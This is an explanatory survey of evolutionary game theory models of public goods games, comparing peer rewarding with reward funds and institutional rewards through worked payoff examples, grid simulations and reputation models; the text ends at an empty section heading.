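# Pool rewarding and peer rewarding in public goods games

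## The public goods game and the ways of paying for rewards

Economists and game theorists use public goods games to study voluntary contributions to something everyone can use, such as street lighting or clean air. Each player decides whether to pay into a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and every player then receives an equal share, including those who paid nothing. The group earns most when everyone pays, yet each player earns more by keeping the money. Rewarding contributors is one possible remedy, but somebody has to pay for the rewards. In peer rewarding, players spend their own money to raise the payoffs of particular other players. In pool rewarding, a common fund pays everyone who meets its eligibility rule.

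### The game and its payoffs

In the simplest version a group has G players. A cooperator contributes 1 to the public good and a defector, or free-rider, contributes nothing. The multiplication factor, r, is the number by which the contributions grow before the group shares them out. If N of a player's fellow members contribute, that player's payoff, in the formulation of Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, is

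- r(N + 1)/G − 1 for a cooperator
- rN/G for a defector

With five players and r = 3, if everyone contributes 1, the pot of 5 becomes 15 and each player receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If one player defects, the pot of 4 becomes 12 and each share is 2.4. The defector keeps all 2.4, while the four cooperators each net 1.4. Defecting therefore earns the defector an extra 0.4 but lowers the group's total gain from 10 to 8. If nobody contributes, everyone earns zero.

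The game is called linear because each unit contributed adds the same amount, r/G, to every player's payoff. In the example, a contributor gets back 0.6 of each unit and so loses 0.4, whatever the others do. Contributing lowers a player's own payoff whenever r is smaller than the group size, G, but raises the group's total payoff whenever r is above 1. The game is a dilemma when both conditions hold.

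Laboratory versions usually let players contribute any part of an endowment. *Promoting Cooperation* (Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) describes the common design. Players divide tokens between a private account, which pays only its owner, and a group account, which pays every member. Here r is the total a token earns for the group in the group account, divided by what it would earn in the private account. Some models change the sharing rule, which changes what r means. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) divides each contribution among the other participants only. Contributors then get nothing back from their own contributions, so players earn more by defecting however large r is.

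### Free-riding on contributions and on rewards

First-order free-riding is taking a share of the public good without contributing. Rewards can make it unprofitable, but they also make another kind of free-riding possible. Suppose that each of the five players can spend 0.1 to give a fellow contributor 0.3. If all five contribute and each rewards the other four, everyone spends 0.4 on rewards, receives 1.2, and finishes with 2.8. A player who stops contributing and rewarding loses the 1.2 and finishes with 2.4, so contributing is the better choice.

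A player who keeps contributing but stops rewarding earns 3.2. This player is a second-order free-rider, who pays for the public good but leaves others to pay for the rewards that sustain it. If everyone does this, the rewards disappear, contributors earn 2 again, and a lone defector again earns 2.4. Pal and Hilbe (2022), in *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, point out that the problem arises only in groups of more than two, because in a pair no one else could provide the reward. The same problem arises when people pay to punish free-riders.

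Standard theory predicts that a promise of rewards will not persuade self-interested players to contribute. Once a player has seen the contributions, they have no reason to spend money on a reward, and the others can foresee this. Any explanation of why rewards work must therefore either include a reason for people to give them or assume that the players don't make that decision.

### Five choices in the design of a reward

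Three ways of paying for rewards recur in the literature. The first is peer rewarding. In Szolnoki and Perc's *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010), "rewarding cooperators" contribute to the public good and also pay to reward every other contributor in their group, while pure cooperators collect these rewards and give none. The second is a reward fund, a pool that players fill voluntarily. In Sasaki and Uchida's *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games* (2013), volunteers pay into the fund before the game. The fund is multiplied by its own factor, and all contributors to the public good then share it. The third is institutional reward, which is funded by an outside budget or compulsory fees. In Sasaki's model, every participant pays an entrance fee to an institution, which divides a reward budget among those who contribute.

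The arrangements differ in who pays, who chooses the recipients, who is eligible, whether payers commit before or after seeing the contributions, and whether the reward is worth more to the recipient than it costs. These choices can vary separately.

Second-order free-riding can arise when players fund the rewards voluntarily, because they can stop paying. A model in which a central authority controls the rewards rules this problem out by assumption, as Sasaki acknowledges. Such a model can show what a given budget achieves, but not how a group came to have an authority with a budget.

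Nosenzo and Sefton distinguish whether incentives are discretionary or follow a rule from who holds any discretion, which may be every group member or one "central monitor". When a monitor spends a common budget, the money is pooled, as in pool rewarding, but its use is discretionary, as in peer rewarding. Contributors cannot be sure of payment, particularly if the monitor may keep whatever is left over.

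Reward funds differ in whom they pay as well as in how they are funded. Sasaki and Uchida's fund pays everyone who contributed to the public good, including second-order free-riders, who put nothing into the fund. In *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2015) restrict payment to those who paid into the fund, which excludes second-order free-riders. They also let defectors run a fund for one another, a form of antisocial rewarding.

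How much a rewarder spends depends partly on when they pay. A peer rewarder who pays after seeing the contributions spends nothing in a group of defectors and the most in a group of cooperators (0 and 0.4 in the example above). Someone who pays a fixed sum into a fund beforehand spends the same in both. *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* similarly points out that members of punishment funds pay before they know who the free-riders are, and so give up some efficiency in exchange for stability.

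The last choice is the impact-to-cost ratio, the amount the recipient gains for each unit the giver spends, which is 3 in the example. At a ratio of 1, a reward is a transfer and leaves the group's total unchanged. Above 1, rewarding creates wealth by itself. Five players who contributed nothing to the public good but exchanged rewards at the example's rates would each end up 0.8 ahead. Higher earnings in a group with rewards are therefore weak evidence of higher contributions, and a fund that multiplies its money has an advantage over peers who can only hand over cash. High ratios also exist outside models. Nosenzo and Sefton mention employee awards that cost a firm little and mean a lot to the recipient, though they suspect that in many settings no such reward is available.

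| Model | Who pays | Who decides | Who is eligible | When payers commit | Value against cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szolnoki and Perc, 2010 (peer) | Rewarding cooperators | A fixed strategy | Every other contributor in the group | Cost depends on how many contribute | Two separate parameters |
| Pal and Hilbe (peer) | Any player who chooses to | Each player | Contributors, defectors, both or neither | After seeing contributions | Two separate parameters |
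| Sasaki and Uchida (fund) | Volunteers | A fixed rule | All contributors to the public good | Before the game | Fund grows by a factor above 1 |
| Szolnoki and Perc, 2015 (members' fund) | Members of each fund | A fixed rule | Members of the same fund | A fixed payment every game | Factor above 1 if at least two pay |
| Sasaki (institution) | All participants, through a fee | An institution, by rule | All contributors to the public good | Before the game | Reward budget set separately from the fee |

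Authors use "pool" for several of these rows, and they use "institutional" just as loosely. Perc and colleagues call pool rewarding the institutionalised variant of peer rewarding, although the players in their model run the pools themselves. Pal and Hilbe also use "institutionalized rewards" for models of players' own reward funds. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), by contrast, institutional incentives are those for which an external authority spends the resources. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) compares its "pool reward" to a matching fund for charity, in which contributors donate to an outside nonprofit source.

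A small difference in the rules can determine whether pool rewarding can start from nothing. In Sasaki and Uchida's fund, a lone volunteer among defectors is the only one eligible for the reward and gets back the whole multiplied payment. If the profit exceeds the cost of contributing to the public good, one volunteer is enough to get the fund going. Szolnoki and Perc's 2015 model returns a lone member's payment unmultiplied to prevent self-rewarding, and *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* also gives no reward unless a second member joins. In both, nothing offsets the lone volunteer's loss on the public good.

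### How strategies spread in a model

Most of the theory comes from evolutionary game theory, which asks how common each strategy becomes over time when successful strategies spread. Its standard tool is the replicator dynamics. If x is the share of the population using some strategy, P that strategy's average payoff and P̄ the average payoff of the whole population, then

rate of change of x = x(P − P̄)

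A strategy that earns more than average grows in proportion to the difference. With r = 3 and random groups of five, defectors earn 0.4 more than cooperators on average, whatever the mixture of the two. The cooperators' share x therefore changes at the rate −0.4x(1 − x), so it falls toward zero from any starting point below 100%.

Players in such a model don't need to calculate or reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a simple form of learning that gives the same equation. Each player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen other and, if the other did better, copies that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Players cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses, so theorists introduce a few newcomers who use it and see what happens to them.

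A strategy can invade when rare if a few players using it earn more than the established population. It is stable when common if any small group of newcomers earns less than the residents. In the earlier example, residents earn 2.8 where everyone contributes and rewards. Rare defectors earn 2.4 and die out, but rare pure cooperators earn 3.2 and spread. Once pure cooperators have taken over, they earn only 2, so defectors, who earn 2.4, can invade. In a population of defectors everyone earns zero, and a lone rewarding cooperator earns −0.4 because it contributes to the public good but has nobody to exchange rewards with. Defection is therefore stable, and the rewards only delay its spread. Under other rules, a population may settle into a lasting mixture, cycle endlessly among strategies, or have two stable states, in which case the outcome depends on the starting point.

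All this assumes a well-mixed population, in which groups form at random. In a structured population, players meet mainly their neighbours. The usual model is a square grid on which each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five and occasionally considers copying one of the four adjacent players. The choice is noisy. At the noise level Szolnoki and Perc use, a player copies a neighbour who is better off by 1 about 88% of the time and one who is worse off by 1 about 12% of the time.

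Placing players on a grid changes the outcome even without rewards. In a well-mixed population of five-player groups, cooperators die out whenever r is below 5. On the grid, Perc and colleagues report, they survive once r exceeds 3.74 and eliminate defectors above 5.49. Cooperators on the grid form clusters, and those in the interior share mostly with each other. The baseline for judging whether rewards help cooperation on a grid is therefore 3.74, not 5. Simulations can also mislead if the grid is too small, because a strategy may die out by chance and end a cycle that depends on all the strategies being present.

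### What models, laboratory games and field studies can show

A model can show whether, under its assumptions, a reward fund could spread among imitators, and which rule is responsible. It can't show whether people behave like those imitators. Perc and colleagues note that many experiments on fixed networks failed to find the stable cooperation that theory seemed to predict. Later experiments did find it, but only where the ratio of the benefit of cooperating to its cost exceeded the number of neighbours.

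Laboratory games use real money and let experimenters change one design choice while holding the rest fixed. They also provide a baseline for judging reward schemes. When people play a public goods game once, they contribute about half of their money on average, though many give everything or nothing. When the game repeats, contributions fall in almost every country where researchers have run it. Perc and colleagues attribute the fall to conditional cooperators, who want to contribute if others do and stop when they find free-riders in the group. A reward scheme therefore has two separate goals, to raise contributions and to stop their decline.

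If a laboratory experiment reproduces a model's incentives exactly, the participants may simply work out which choice pays best. A positive result is then evidence that the mechanism can work once someone has set it up, but much weaker evidence that it sustains cooperation in ordinary life.

Field studies provide the most direct evidence on whether a reward works in practice, because they cover awards and payments where the public good is real and the recipients have jobs, neighbours and reputations. However, researchers can seldom measure r or how much recipients value an award, and an existing scheme usually fixes several of the five design choices at once. Randomly assigning the reward can show that the scheme as a whole changed behaviour, but researchers need to vary the design further to find out which part did so.

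## Models in which individuals reward each other

Second-order free-riding threatens any system of peer rewards, so theorists ask whether rewarders can survive alongside contributors who give no rewards. Rewarders sometimes survive on a grid because they cluster together and mostly reward each other. They do better if they reward only when defectors are spreading, or if other players can find out who gives rewards and base their contributions on that.

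### What rewarders earn

In Szolnoki and Perc's 2010 model, each player has k neighbours and plays in groups of k + 1. A rewarding cooperator gives β/k to every other contributor in the group and pays γ/k for each of these rewards. If N_C of a player's k partners are pure cooperators and N_R are rewarding cooperators, the payoffs are

- r(N_C + N_R + 1)/(k + 1) − 1 + βN_R/k for a pure cooperator
- r(N_C + N_R)/(k + 1) for a defector
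- the pure cooperator's payoff minus γ(N_C + N_R)/k for a rewarding cooperator

Because the reward and its cost are both divided by k, a player can receive at most β in rewards from one group, and a rewarder can spend at most γ there. In a group of five (k = 4) with r = 2, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, each reward costs the rewarder 0.0125 and gives the recipient 0.225, an impact-to-cost ratio of 18.

| Player | The other four members | Payoff |
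|---|---|---|
| Rewarding cooperator | Four defectors | −0.6 |
| Defector | One rewarding cooperator, three defectors | 0.4 |
| Rewarding cooperator | Four rewarding cooperators | 1.85 |
| Defector | Four rewarding cooperators | 1.6 |
| Pure cooperator | Four rewarding cooperators | 1.9 |
| Pure cooperator | Four pure cooperators | 1 |
| Defector | Four pure cooperators | 1.6 |

A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.4 of it, a net loss of 0.6. Each rewarding partner gives a contributor 0.225, so a player who contributes but does not reward gains by contributing if at least three partners reward. A lone rewarder among defectors receives no rewards to offset the loss. When all five members reward, nobody gains by defecting, but any member can raise their payoff from 1.85 to 1.9 by contributing without rewarding.

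A rewarder's costs rise as cooperation spreads, in this model from 0.0125 with one contributing partner to 0.05 with four. The payments have to continue after everyone is contributing, because contributing isn't worthwhile without them. Hilbe and Sigmund (2010) point out in *Incentives and opportunism* that punishment has the opposite pattern, costing a lot when most players defect and little when few do. An outside institution could subsidise the rewarders, but this model doesn't include one.

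As in the earlier example with r = 3, a well-mixed population returns to defection, however small γ is.

### Clusters of rewarders on a grid

Szolnoki and Perc placed the three strategies at random on a square grid, in equal proportions, and let players copy their neighbours until the shares settled. Without rewards, cooperators need an r of 3.74 to survive. Szolnoki and Perc used two values below this threshold, 2 and 3.5, and one above it, 4.4.

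| r | Survivors without rewards | Survivors as the reward β increases, when rewarding is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Defectors | Defectors; defectors and rewarders; rewarders; all three; both kinds of cooperator |
| 3.5 | Defectors | Defectors; defectors and rewarders; all three; both kinds of cooperator |
| 4.4 | Defectors and pure cooperators | Defectors and one kind of cooperator; all three; both kinds of cooperator |

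At r = 2 and γ = 0.01, very small rewards have no effect. Somewhat larger rewards let rewarders survive in compact clusters and soon take over the whole grid. Once β passes 0.775, pure cooperators can survive on the rewards, and defectors return as well. The defectors die out again at about β = 0.873, leaving a mixture of rewarders and pure cooperators.

The defectors return because the three strategies replace each other in a cycle. Szolnoki and Perc illustrate this with the parameter values of the group above, starting from a grid divided into blocks of each strategy. Rewarders spread into the defectors' territory because they give each other large rewards. Pure cooperators then spread among the rewarders, receiving rewards without giving any. As they move away from the rewarders they lose this income, and at r = 2 defectors replace them. Rewarders then replace the defectors.

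Pure cooperators can spread among rewarders without always replacing them. With the values above, a single pure cooperator surrounded by rewarders earns a total of 9.5 from its five groups. Each neighboring rewarder shares two of those groups and misses out on a reward in both, so it earns 8.8 and is likely to copy the pure cooperator. But a pure cooperator surrounded by other pure cooperators earns only 5, while a rewarder deep inside a cluster of rewarders earns 9.25. Rewarders can therefore persist in clusters even when no defectors are left.

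Moderate rewards can therefore work better than higher ones, but only over a limited range of β. At γ = 0.01, there are no defectors just below β = 0.775, but some remain between 0.775 and 0.873. Still larger rewards remove them again. This harmful range is fairly narrow, but its upper end is higher when rewarding costs more. At γ = 0.05, the cycle still continues at β = 0.9.

At r = 3.5, rewarders can survive with much smaller rewards than at r = 2, but they never take over the grid alone, and a wider range of rewards and costs produces the cycle. In simulations with γ = 0.05, the defectors' share reached about 19%, well above its peak in the simulations at r = 2. Szolnoki and Perc attribute the increase to the higher r, which helps pure cooperators and so gives defectors more players to exploit. They compare this to the way feeding prey ultimately benefits predators. Their explanation fits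 the wider range of the cycle, but the 19% figure is weaker evidence for it because the r = 2 simulations used a lower rewarding cost (γ = 0.01), and Szolnoki and Perc also found that defectors gain more from the cycle when that cost is high.

Small rewards have a different effect at r = 4.4, where pure cooperators and rewarders form separate clusters, each surrounded by defectors. Whichever type replaces defectors faster eventually displaces the other. With γ = 0.001, pure cooperators win at β = 0.003 and rewarders at β = 0.004, but the share of defectors hardly differs between the two cases. So even when everyone who contributes also gives rewards, the rewards might account for very little of the cooperation. Larger rewards reduce defection at this r, but at γ = 0.01 the defectors disappear only when β exceeds 0.58.

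Overall, rewards in these simulations help most where the public good is least productive. Szolnoki and Perc do not conclude that rewards make defection unviable, since defectors survive over a large range of parameters. The simulations also begin with rewarders on about a third of the grid, so they are good evidence about whether an established group of rewarders can persist, but much weaker evidence about how the first rewarders could become established.

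### Rewarding only when defectors spread

Constant rewards are wasteful where everyone already contributes. In *Evolutionary advantages of adaptive rewarding*, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) let rewarders adjust their rewards, which start at zero. Whenever a player switches to defection by copying a defector, every rewarder who shares a group with that player raises its rewards by one step. A step adds Δ/k to each reward and αΔ/k to its cost, so α is the cost of giving one unit of reward. Every second round, rewarders lower their rewards by one step until the rewards are back at zero.

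With r = 2 and α = 0.1, constant rewards leave some defectors at almost every reward size, because the cycle begins nearly as soon as rewarders can invade defectors. Adaptive rewards reduce defection at much lower values of Δ, and rewarders take over the grid as Δ increases. Pure cooperators never become established. Constant rewards reliably eliminate defectors only if α is below 0.05, which means an impact-to-cost ratio above 20. The worked group's ratio is 18, which is slightly too low.

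The advantage comes from letting the rewards lapse. In a region without defectors, rewarders soon stop giving rewards. Pure cooperators there then have no rewards to collect and no cost to avoid, so they earn the same as rewarders and gain nothing from second-order free-riding. Once defectors have died out everywhere, chance decides which kind of cooperator takes over. Rewarders usually win because they are in the majority by then, and a few newly arriving defectors would further improve their chances.

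Pure cooperators, the second-order free-riders, survive under some conditions. At r = 4.4 they can coexist with defectors even without rewards. If rewards are costly enough, pure cooperators and defectors form stable patches that rewarders cannot eliminate, and at still higher costs the rewarders die out. With Δ = 0.4, for instance, rewarders beat pure cooperators at α = 0.5 and lose to them at α = 0.9. At r = 3.5, pure cooperators survive only in small patches along the borders between rewarders and defectors. If the cost of rewards rises further, these patches disappear before the rewarders do, because the pure cooperators also depend on the rewards.

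At the same relative cost (α = 0.4), adaptive punishment eliminated defectors with a weaker response than adaptive rewarding needed. Rewarders advanced faster into the defectors' territory but left a ragged border along which defectors survived. Punishers advanced slowly in a compact front and eventually eliminated the defectors. Szolnoki and Perc suggest that this may help explain why societies maintain order mainly through sanctions. The shape of a border on a simulated grid seems weak evidence for this, particularly because real legal systems also have courts and use taxes to pay for their sanctions.

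The adaptive model also relies on rewarders noticing every local success of a defector and responding by the same fixed amount. It doesn't include rewarders who would save money by responding a little less than their neighbours.

### What depends on the grid and the imitation rule

Rewarders survive in both of these models because of the grid. Szolnoki and Perc report that their 2010 results hold for reasonable changes to the network and the group size. The results can't hold for a network so well connected that it amounts to random mixing, since clusters would then give no protection. Simulations can't show how far people who reward contributors interact mainly with others who do the same in practice.

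The imitation rule also affects the results. Players in these simulations respond fairly strongly to differences in earnings. In the example of the single pure cooperator earning 9.5 beside rewarders earning 8.8, a rewarder who considers copying the cooperator does so with a probability of about 80%. Under weak selection, a common assumption in mathematical work, payoffs only slightly influence whom players copy, and the probability would be barely above 50%.

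*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) derives equations for weak selection with any number of strategies. The equations assume an infinite population in which everyone has the same number of neighbours and no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. If players compare themselves with a random neighbour, as in the reward simulations, a strategy spreads when its users earn more than their immediate neighbours. Under death-birth updating, another standard rule, its users must instead earn more than players two steps away. A result obtained with one rule may therefore not hold under the other.

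Wang and colleagues work through in detail a case in which cooperators punish defectors instead of rewarding each other. They find that strong enough punishment either eliminates defectors or produces a cycle, which agrees qualitatively with earlier simulations in which payoffs mattered more. This makes it more likely that the reward cycle would also persist if the strength of selection changed, though the exact thresholds, such as β = 0.775, would probably change.

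### Reputation as a reason to reward

In the grid models, pure cooperators contribute whether or not their partners give rewards, so rewarding them doesn't change what they do next. If players can learn who gives rewards and respond to it, a rewarder may gain more from extra contributions than the rewards cost.

*Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) models rewarding between two players. Each can give the other a gift, and anyone who receives a gift can reward the giver. In the paper's numerical example, a gift costs 1 and is worth 3, and a reward costs 1 and is worth 2, so giving is worthwhile if more than half of the population would reward it.

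Without reputation, the population ends up with almost no gifts. When nobody gives, people who would reward a gift never have to do so, and their share can drift upwards by chance. If that share passes one half, giving spreads. But recipients who keep the gift without rewarding it then do better than those who reward, and once they are common, people who give do worse than those who don't. Giving then disappears again, though a minority may still be willing to reward a gift.

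Even a small chance that selfish players will recognise a rewarder, and give in order to earn the reward, destabilises this state. Known rewarders then receive gifts that others don't, so rewarders spread, followed by givers. But if givers rarely find out who fails to reward, non-rewarders still take over among the givers and the cycle starts again. The population may keep to one strategy for a long time before switching abruptly to the next, and even the long-run average shares of the strategies don't settle.

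This result also depends on how players learn. If they occasionally switch to the best available strategy, instead of copying others who earn more, the population settles at a mixture of all four strategies. In the numerical example, with a 10% chance of each kind of recognition, only about 22% of players would give.

Cooperation becomes stable when players are likely enough to know who doesn't reward. Suppose that helping a partner brings the partner a benefit b, that a reward costs γ, and that players help unless they know the partner won't reward them. A partner who stops rewarding saves γ but loses b whenever the other player knows about it. If that happens with probability λ, rewarding gives the higher payoff when λ exceeds γ/b. Hilbe and Sigmund obtain this threshold, as do Pal and Hilbe. With a benefit of 4 and a reward cost of 1, players need to know whether their partner rewards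 more than a quarter of the time.

Sigmund and colleagues assumed that some players respond to reputation. Hilbe and Sigmund let this responsiveness evolve, and added players who punish defectors. They found that rewards can be important at the start, even if they don't last. In a simulated population of 100 defectors with no information about one another, another strategy took over after almost 500,000 mutations on average when punishment was the only incentive, and after about 500 when rewards were also available.

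Punishers then replaced the rewarders, because when everyone contributes, a punisher receives rewards and has nobody to punish, so pays nothing. This change makes the population poorer if rewards are worth more than they cost. It also depends on the assumption, which Hilbe and Sigmund acknowledge, that players don't reward each other for rewarding. In a long relationship, people who receive no reward from a partner may stop rewarding that partner, which would remove the punishers' advantage.

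Two-player models leave out second-order free-riding on other people's rewards. Hauert (2010), in *Replicator dynamics of reward & reputation in public goods games*, studied reward and reputation in groups. Hilbe and Sigmund also cite Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004) for similar results in public goods games with more than two players.

In Pal and Hilbe's group model, players have a probability λ of learning how everyone else in the group rewards before they contribute. Otherwise, they learn nothing. A player who stops rewarding saves the cost of a reward for each partner, but may lose a share of that partner's contribution. In the group of five described earlier, that share is 0.4 and the reward costs 0.0125, so a chance of discovery of about 3% would be enough to deter a player whose rewards the others needed.

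However, the others may not need one player's rewards in order to contribute. Contributing in that group is worthwhile with three rewarding partners, and each player has four when everyone rewards, so one player can stop rewarding without changing anyone else's decision to contribute. Everyone has a reason to reward only if four rewards cover the 0.6 cost of contributing and three don't. The reward per partner must therefore be between 0.15 and 0.2, compared with 0.225 in the example. Moderate rewards are again better than high ones at keeping everyone rewarding, here because high rewards make some of the rewarders unnecessary.

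Cooperation can still be stable with larger rewards if some players reward and others don't. The non-rewarders earn more, but the rewarders keep rewarding because, if they stopped, others would stop contributing. Whether evolution leads to this mixture depends on how often players try new strategies. In Pal and Hilbe's simulations of four-player groups, second-order free-riders undermined cooperation at higher rewards when mutations were very rare. With more frequent mutations, rewarders and non-rewarders coexisted and earned the same on average, because rewarders were more likely to be in cooperative groups, which made up for the money they spent on rewards.

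Reputation therefore explains peer rewarding more convincingly than clustering alone, because it gives the rewarder something in return. But it requires players to know how others respond to contributions, which is harder to observe than whether they contribute. Pal and Hilbe also assume that this information is always correct. They suggest that future models let a player's policy become better known each time others see that player give a reward.

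### When rewarding defectors can evolve

Most of these models allow rewards only for contributors. Pal and Hilbe let players reward contributors, defectors, both or neither. If rewards are costly and groups form at random, rewarding defectors is never better than rewarding nobody, and when the model includes reputation, it can discourage contributions. Under these conditions, players do not reward defectors in any of the stable outcomes Pal and Hilbe find.

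They identify two exceptions. The first is a reward that also benefits the giver, such as an activity both people enjoy. Withholding it from a defector means giving up something pleasant, so players may reward everyone, and defection can be stable. In the simulations, this was rare unless players had little information about each other's rewarding. With enough information, nearly all players learned to reward only cooperators, even though rewarding anyone would have benefited them directly.

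The other exception arises when players tend to meet others with the same strategy. A defector who rewards defectors then often receives such rewards in return, and one who stops giving them meets more players who give none. In the pairwise model, most players came to reward defectors when this tendency was intermediate and players had almost no information about how others reward. Even a moderate amount of this information removed the effect. In most of the other cases that Pal and Hilbe simulated, meeting similar players more often favoured cooperation and rewards for cooperators.

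Pal and Hilbe also question the familiar use of criminal organisations as an example of antisocial rewarding. They argue that members reward each other for serving the organisation, which is cooperation within a smaller group, and that the harm to everyone else is incidental. Peer rewards encourage whatever benefits the people who give them, so they promote the public good only if those people share in it.

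## Models in which contributors pay into a reward fund

Peer rewarders can't invade a well-mixed population of defectors. A shared fund solves this problem if the first person to pay in gets back enough to cover both the payment and the cost of contributing to the public good. The fund doesn't prevent second-order free-riding, however, so contributors eventually stop paying and it collapses. In a linear public goods game, defectors then return and the cycle starts again. Cooperation can outlast the fund if the public good needs a minimum number of contributors, or if a system of punishment has taken over by then.

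### Why a fund starts and why it collapses

Sasaki and Unemi (2011), in *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds*, added a voluntary fund to a linear public goods game. Sasaki and Uchida later used the same kind of fund with a different public good. Contributing to the public good costs c. Rewarders also pay c′ into the fund beforehand. The fund multiplies this money by r′ and divides it equally among all m members of the group who contributed to the public good. If i of them are rewarders, and the public good gives every member of the group a benefit B, the payoffs are

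- B − c + c′r′i/m − c′ for a rewarder
- B − c + c′r′i/m for a pure cooperator
- B for a defector

Sasaki and Uchida illustrate the model with groups of five, c = c′ = 0.1 and r′ = 2.5. A lone rewarder among four defectors is the only contributor, so it receives the whole fund of 0.25. After paying 0.1 for the public good and 0.1 into the fund, it is 0.05 ahead of the defectors. More generally, a lone rewarder does better than defectors if

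c′(r′ − 1) > c

that is, if the profit on its payment exceeds the cost of contributing to the public good. The number of rewarders in the group makes no difference, provided there are no pure cooperators. Two rewarders produce a fund of 0.5 and three produce 0.75, so each still receives 0.25. Rewarders therefore stay 0.05 ahead of defectors in any mixture of the two, and they take over from any starting point.

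In a linear game, contributors also get back r/G of what they contribute, so the fund has to cover only c(1 − r/G), which makes the condition easier to meet.

A contributor who pays into the fund adds c′r′ to it but gets back only 1/m of that amount, so paying in is worthwhile only if m is below r′. With r′ = 2.5, a contributor gains 0.15 by paying in when nobody else contributes and 0.025 when one other player does, but loses 0.05 when all five players contribute.

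Once rewarders have replaced the defectors, every group has five contributors. A pure cooperator then earns 0.05 more than a rewarder, so pure cooperators take over. When the last rewarders disappear, the fund is empty and contributing to the public good is a loss, so defectors spread among the pure cooperators. Rewarders can then invade again.

The cycle requires r′ to lie between 1 + c/c′ and the group size, which are 2 and 5 in this example. If r′ is below 2, a lone rewarder can't cover its costs. If r′ is above 5, paying in is profitable even in a full group, so there is no second-order free-riding to undermine the fund.

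Within any group, rewarders and pure cooperators receive the same share of the reward fund, but only rewarders pay into it, so pure cooperators earn c′ more. Rewarders can still earn more on average when contributors are rare, because their groups always have money in the fund and pure cooperators' groups often don't. In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, Sasaki, Uchida and Chen describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference found within every group reverses in the overall average.

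### How much cooperation the cycle produces

Sasaki and Unemi conclude that rewards can maintain cooperation in an infinite population even when nobody can opt out of the game. Their model needs no repeated interaction, reputation or spatial structure. Cooperation keeps recurring in this model, but that doesn't mean most players contribute.

With the payoffs above, in random groups of five with r′ = 2.5, rewarders earn more than pure cooperators on average only when defectors make up more than about 52% of the population. If the public good does not depend on the number of contributors, the three strategies earn the same when the population has about 52% defectors, 32% rewarders and 16% pure cooperators. The population circles around this point without getting closer to it or further away, so the size of the swings depends on where the population started.

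The linear game gives a similar result. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen use five players, a public good with r = 3, and contributions of 1 each to the public good and to a fund that doubles its money. At the balance point, about 64% of players defect and the average payoff is 0.85. Players would earn 2 if everyone contributed to the public good and nobody paid into the fund, and zero if everyone defected.

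Contributors make up a smaller share of the population when groups are larger, unless r′ grows too. With r′ = 2.5 and groups of 50, they make up only about 4.5% of the population at equilibrium. Each contributor's share of the fund shrinks as more people contribute, so paying in becomes unprofitable once there are only a few contributors. Five-player examples could therefore make a voluntary fund look much more effective than it would be in a town or a large firm.

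Whether the cycle persists depends on the model. In simulations by Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, the population spirals into a steady mixture if additional contributions to the public good bring diminishing returns, but the swings widen if returns are increasing.

*Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games* (2021) models a second public goods game that only contributors to the first may enter, which works much like a reward fund. With groups of ten and a factor of 1.8 in the first game, players who contribute to both games can survive if the second game's factor exceeds 1.82. The same condition applies to a lone rewarder in a linear game when both contributions are equal. The population settles into a steady mixture when the second game's factor is 2 but cycles when it is 3.8, so a more productive fund can make cooperation less steady.

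### The same invasion test for peers and for a fund

In the introduction's example of peer rewarding, with r = 3 and groups of five, each rewarder spends 0.1 on each fellow contributor, who receives 0.3. Suppose that each rewarder instead pays 0.4 into a fund that triples the money. When everyone rewards, each player spends 0.4 and receives 1.2 under either scheme, so the two differ only when some players don't reward.

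| Newcomer | Established population and its payoff | Newcomer's payoff with peer rewards | Newcomer's payoff with a fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarder | Defectors, 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Defector | Rewarders, 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Pure cooperator | Rewarders, 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.96 |
| Rewarder | Pure cooperators, 2 | 1.6 | 1.84 |
| Defector | Pure cooperators, 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Rewarders can invade a population of defectors only with the fund. Once rewarders are common, under either pool or peer rewarding, they resist defectors but lose to pure cooperators, who lose to defectors. With the fund, the population therefore cycles instead of staying at defection. Pure cooperators also have a smaller advantage over rewarders with the fund, 0.16 instead of 0.4, because someone who stops paying into it also loses a fifth of the 1.2 that the payment would have produced.

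A single volunteer can start the fund only if they can draw on their own multiplied payment. If the fund instead returns a lone payment without multiplying it, as in Szolnoki and Perc's later model, a lone rewarder earns −0.4, just as with peer rewards. In a population of rewarders and defectors, rewarders then earn more than defectors only if they have at least an even chance of meeting another rewarder, which requires them to make up about 16% of the population.

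Even with this restriction, the fund is easier to start than peer rewarding, which would need rewarders to make up more than half of the population. This is because the fund divides a fixed amount among whoever is eligible, so its rewards are largest when contributors are scarce, which is when peer rewards are smallest. For example, two rewarders in a group with three defectors receive 1.2 each from the fund, but would receive only 0.3 each from one another.

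Whether one volunteer could realistically start a fund depends on where the extra money comes from. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen compare their fund to a matching scheme, in which an outside source adds the money, so a lone volunteer could benefit. But the condition c′(r′ − 1) > c means that the source adds more per payer than it costs to contribute to the public good. With Sasaki and Uchida's values, it adds 0.15 and contributing costs 0.1. If the source instead gave 0.15 to every contributor, contributing would always be worthwhile and there would be no voluntary payments for anyone to avoid. Matching might still appeal to a donor who wants to spend money only where players do too.

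The money might instead grow because the players produce something together, such as a facility that only contributors may use. The gains would then require the players' payments, so a direct subsidy would not be an equivalent alternative. But it is less clear why one person acting alone should get the full benefit of joint production. The result that a fund can start from one volunteer therefore fits a matching scheme better than a cooperative venture.

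### When the public good needs enough contributors

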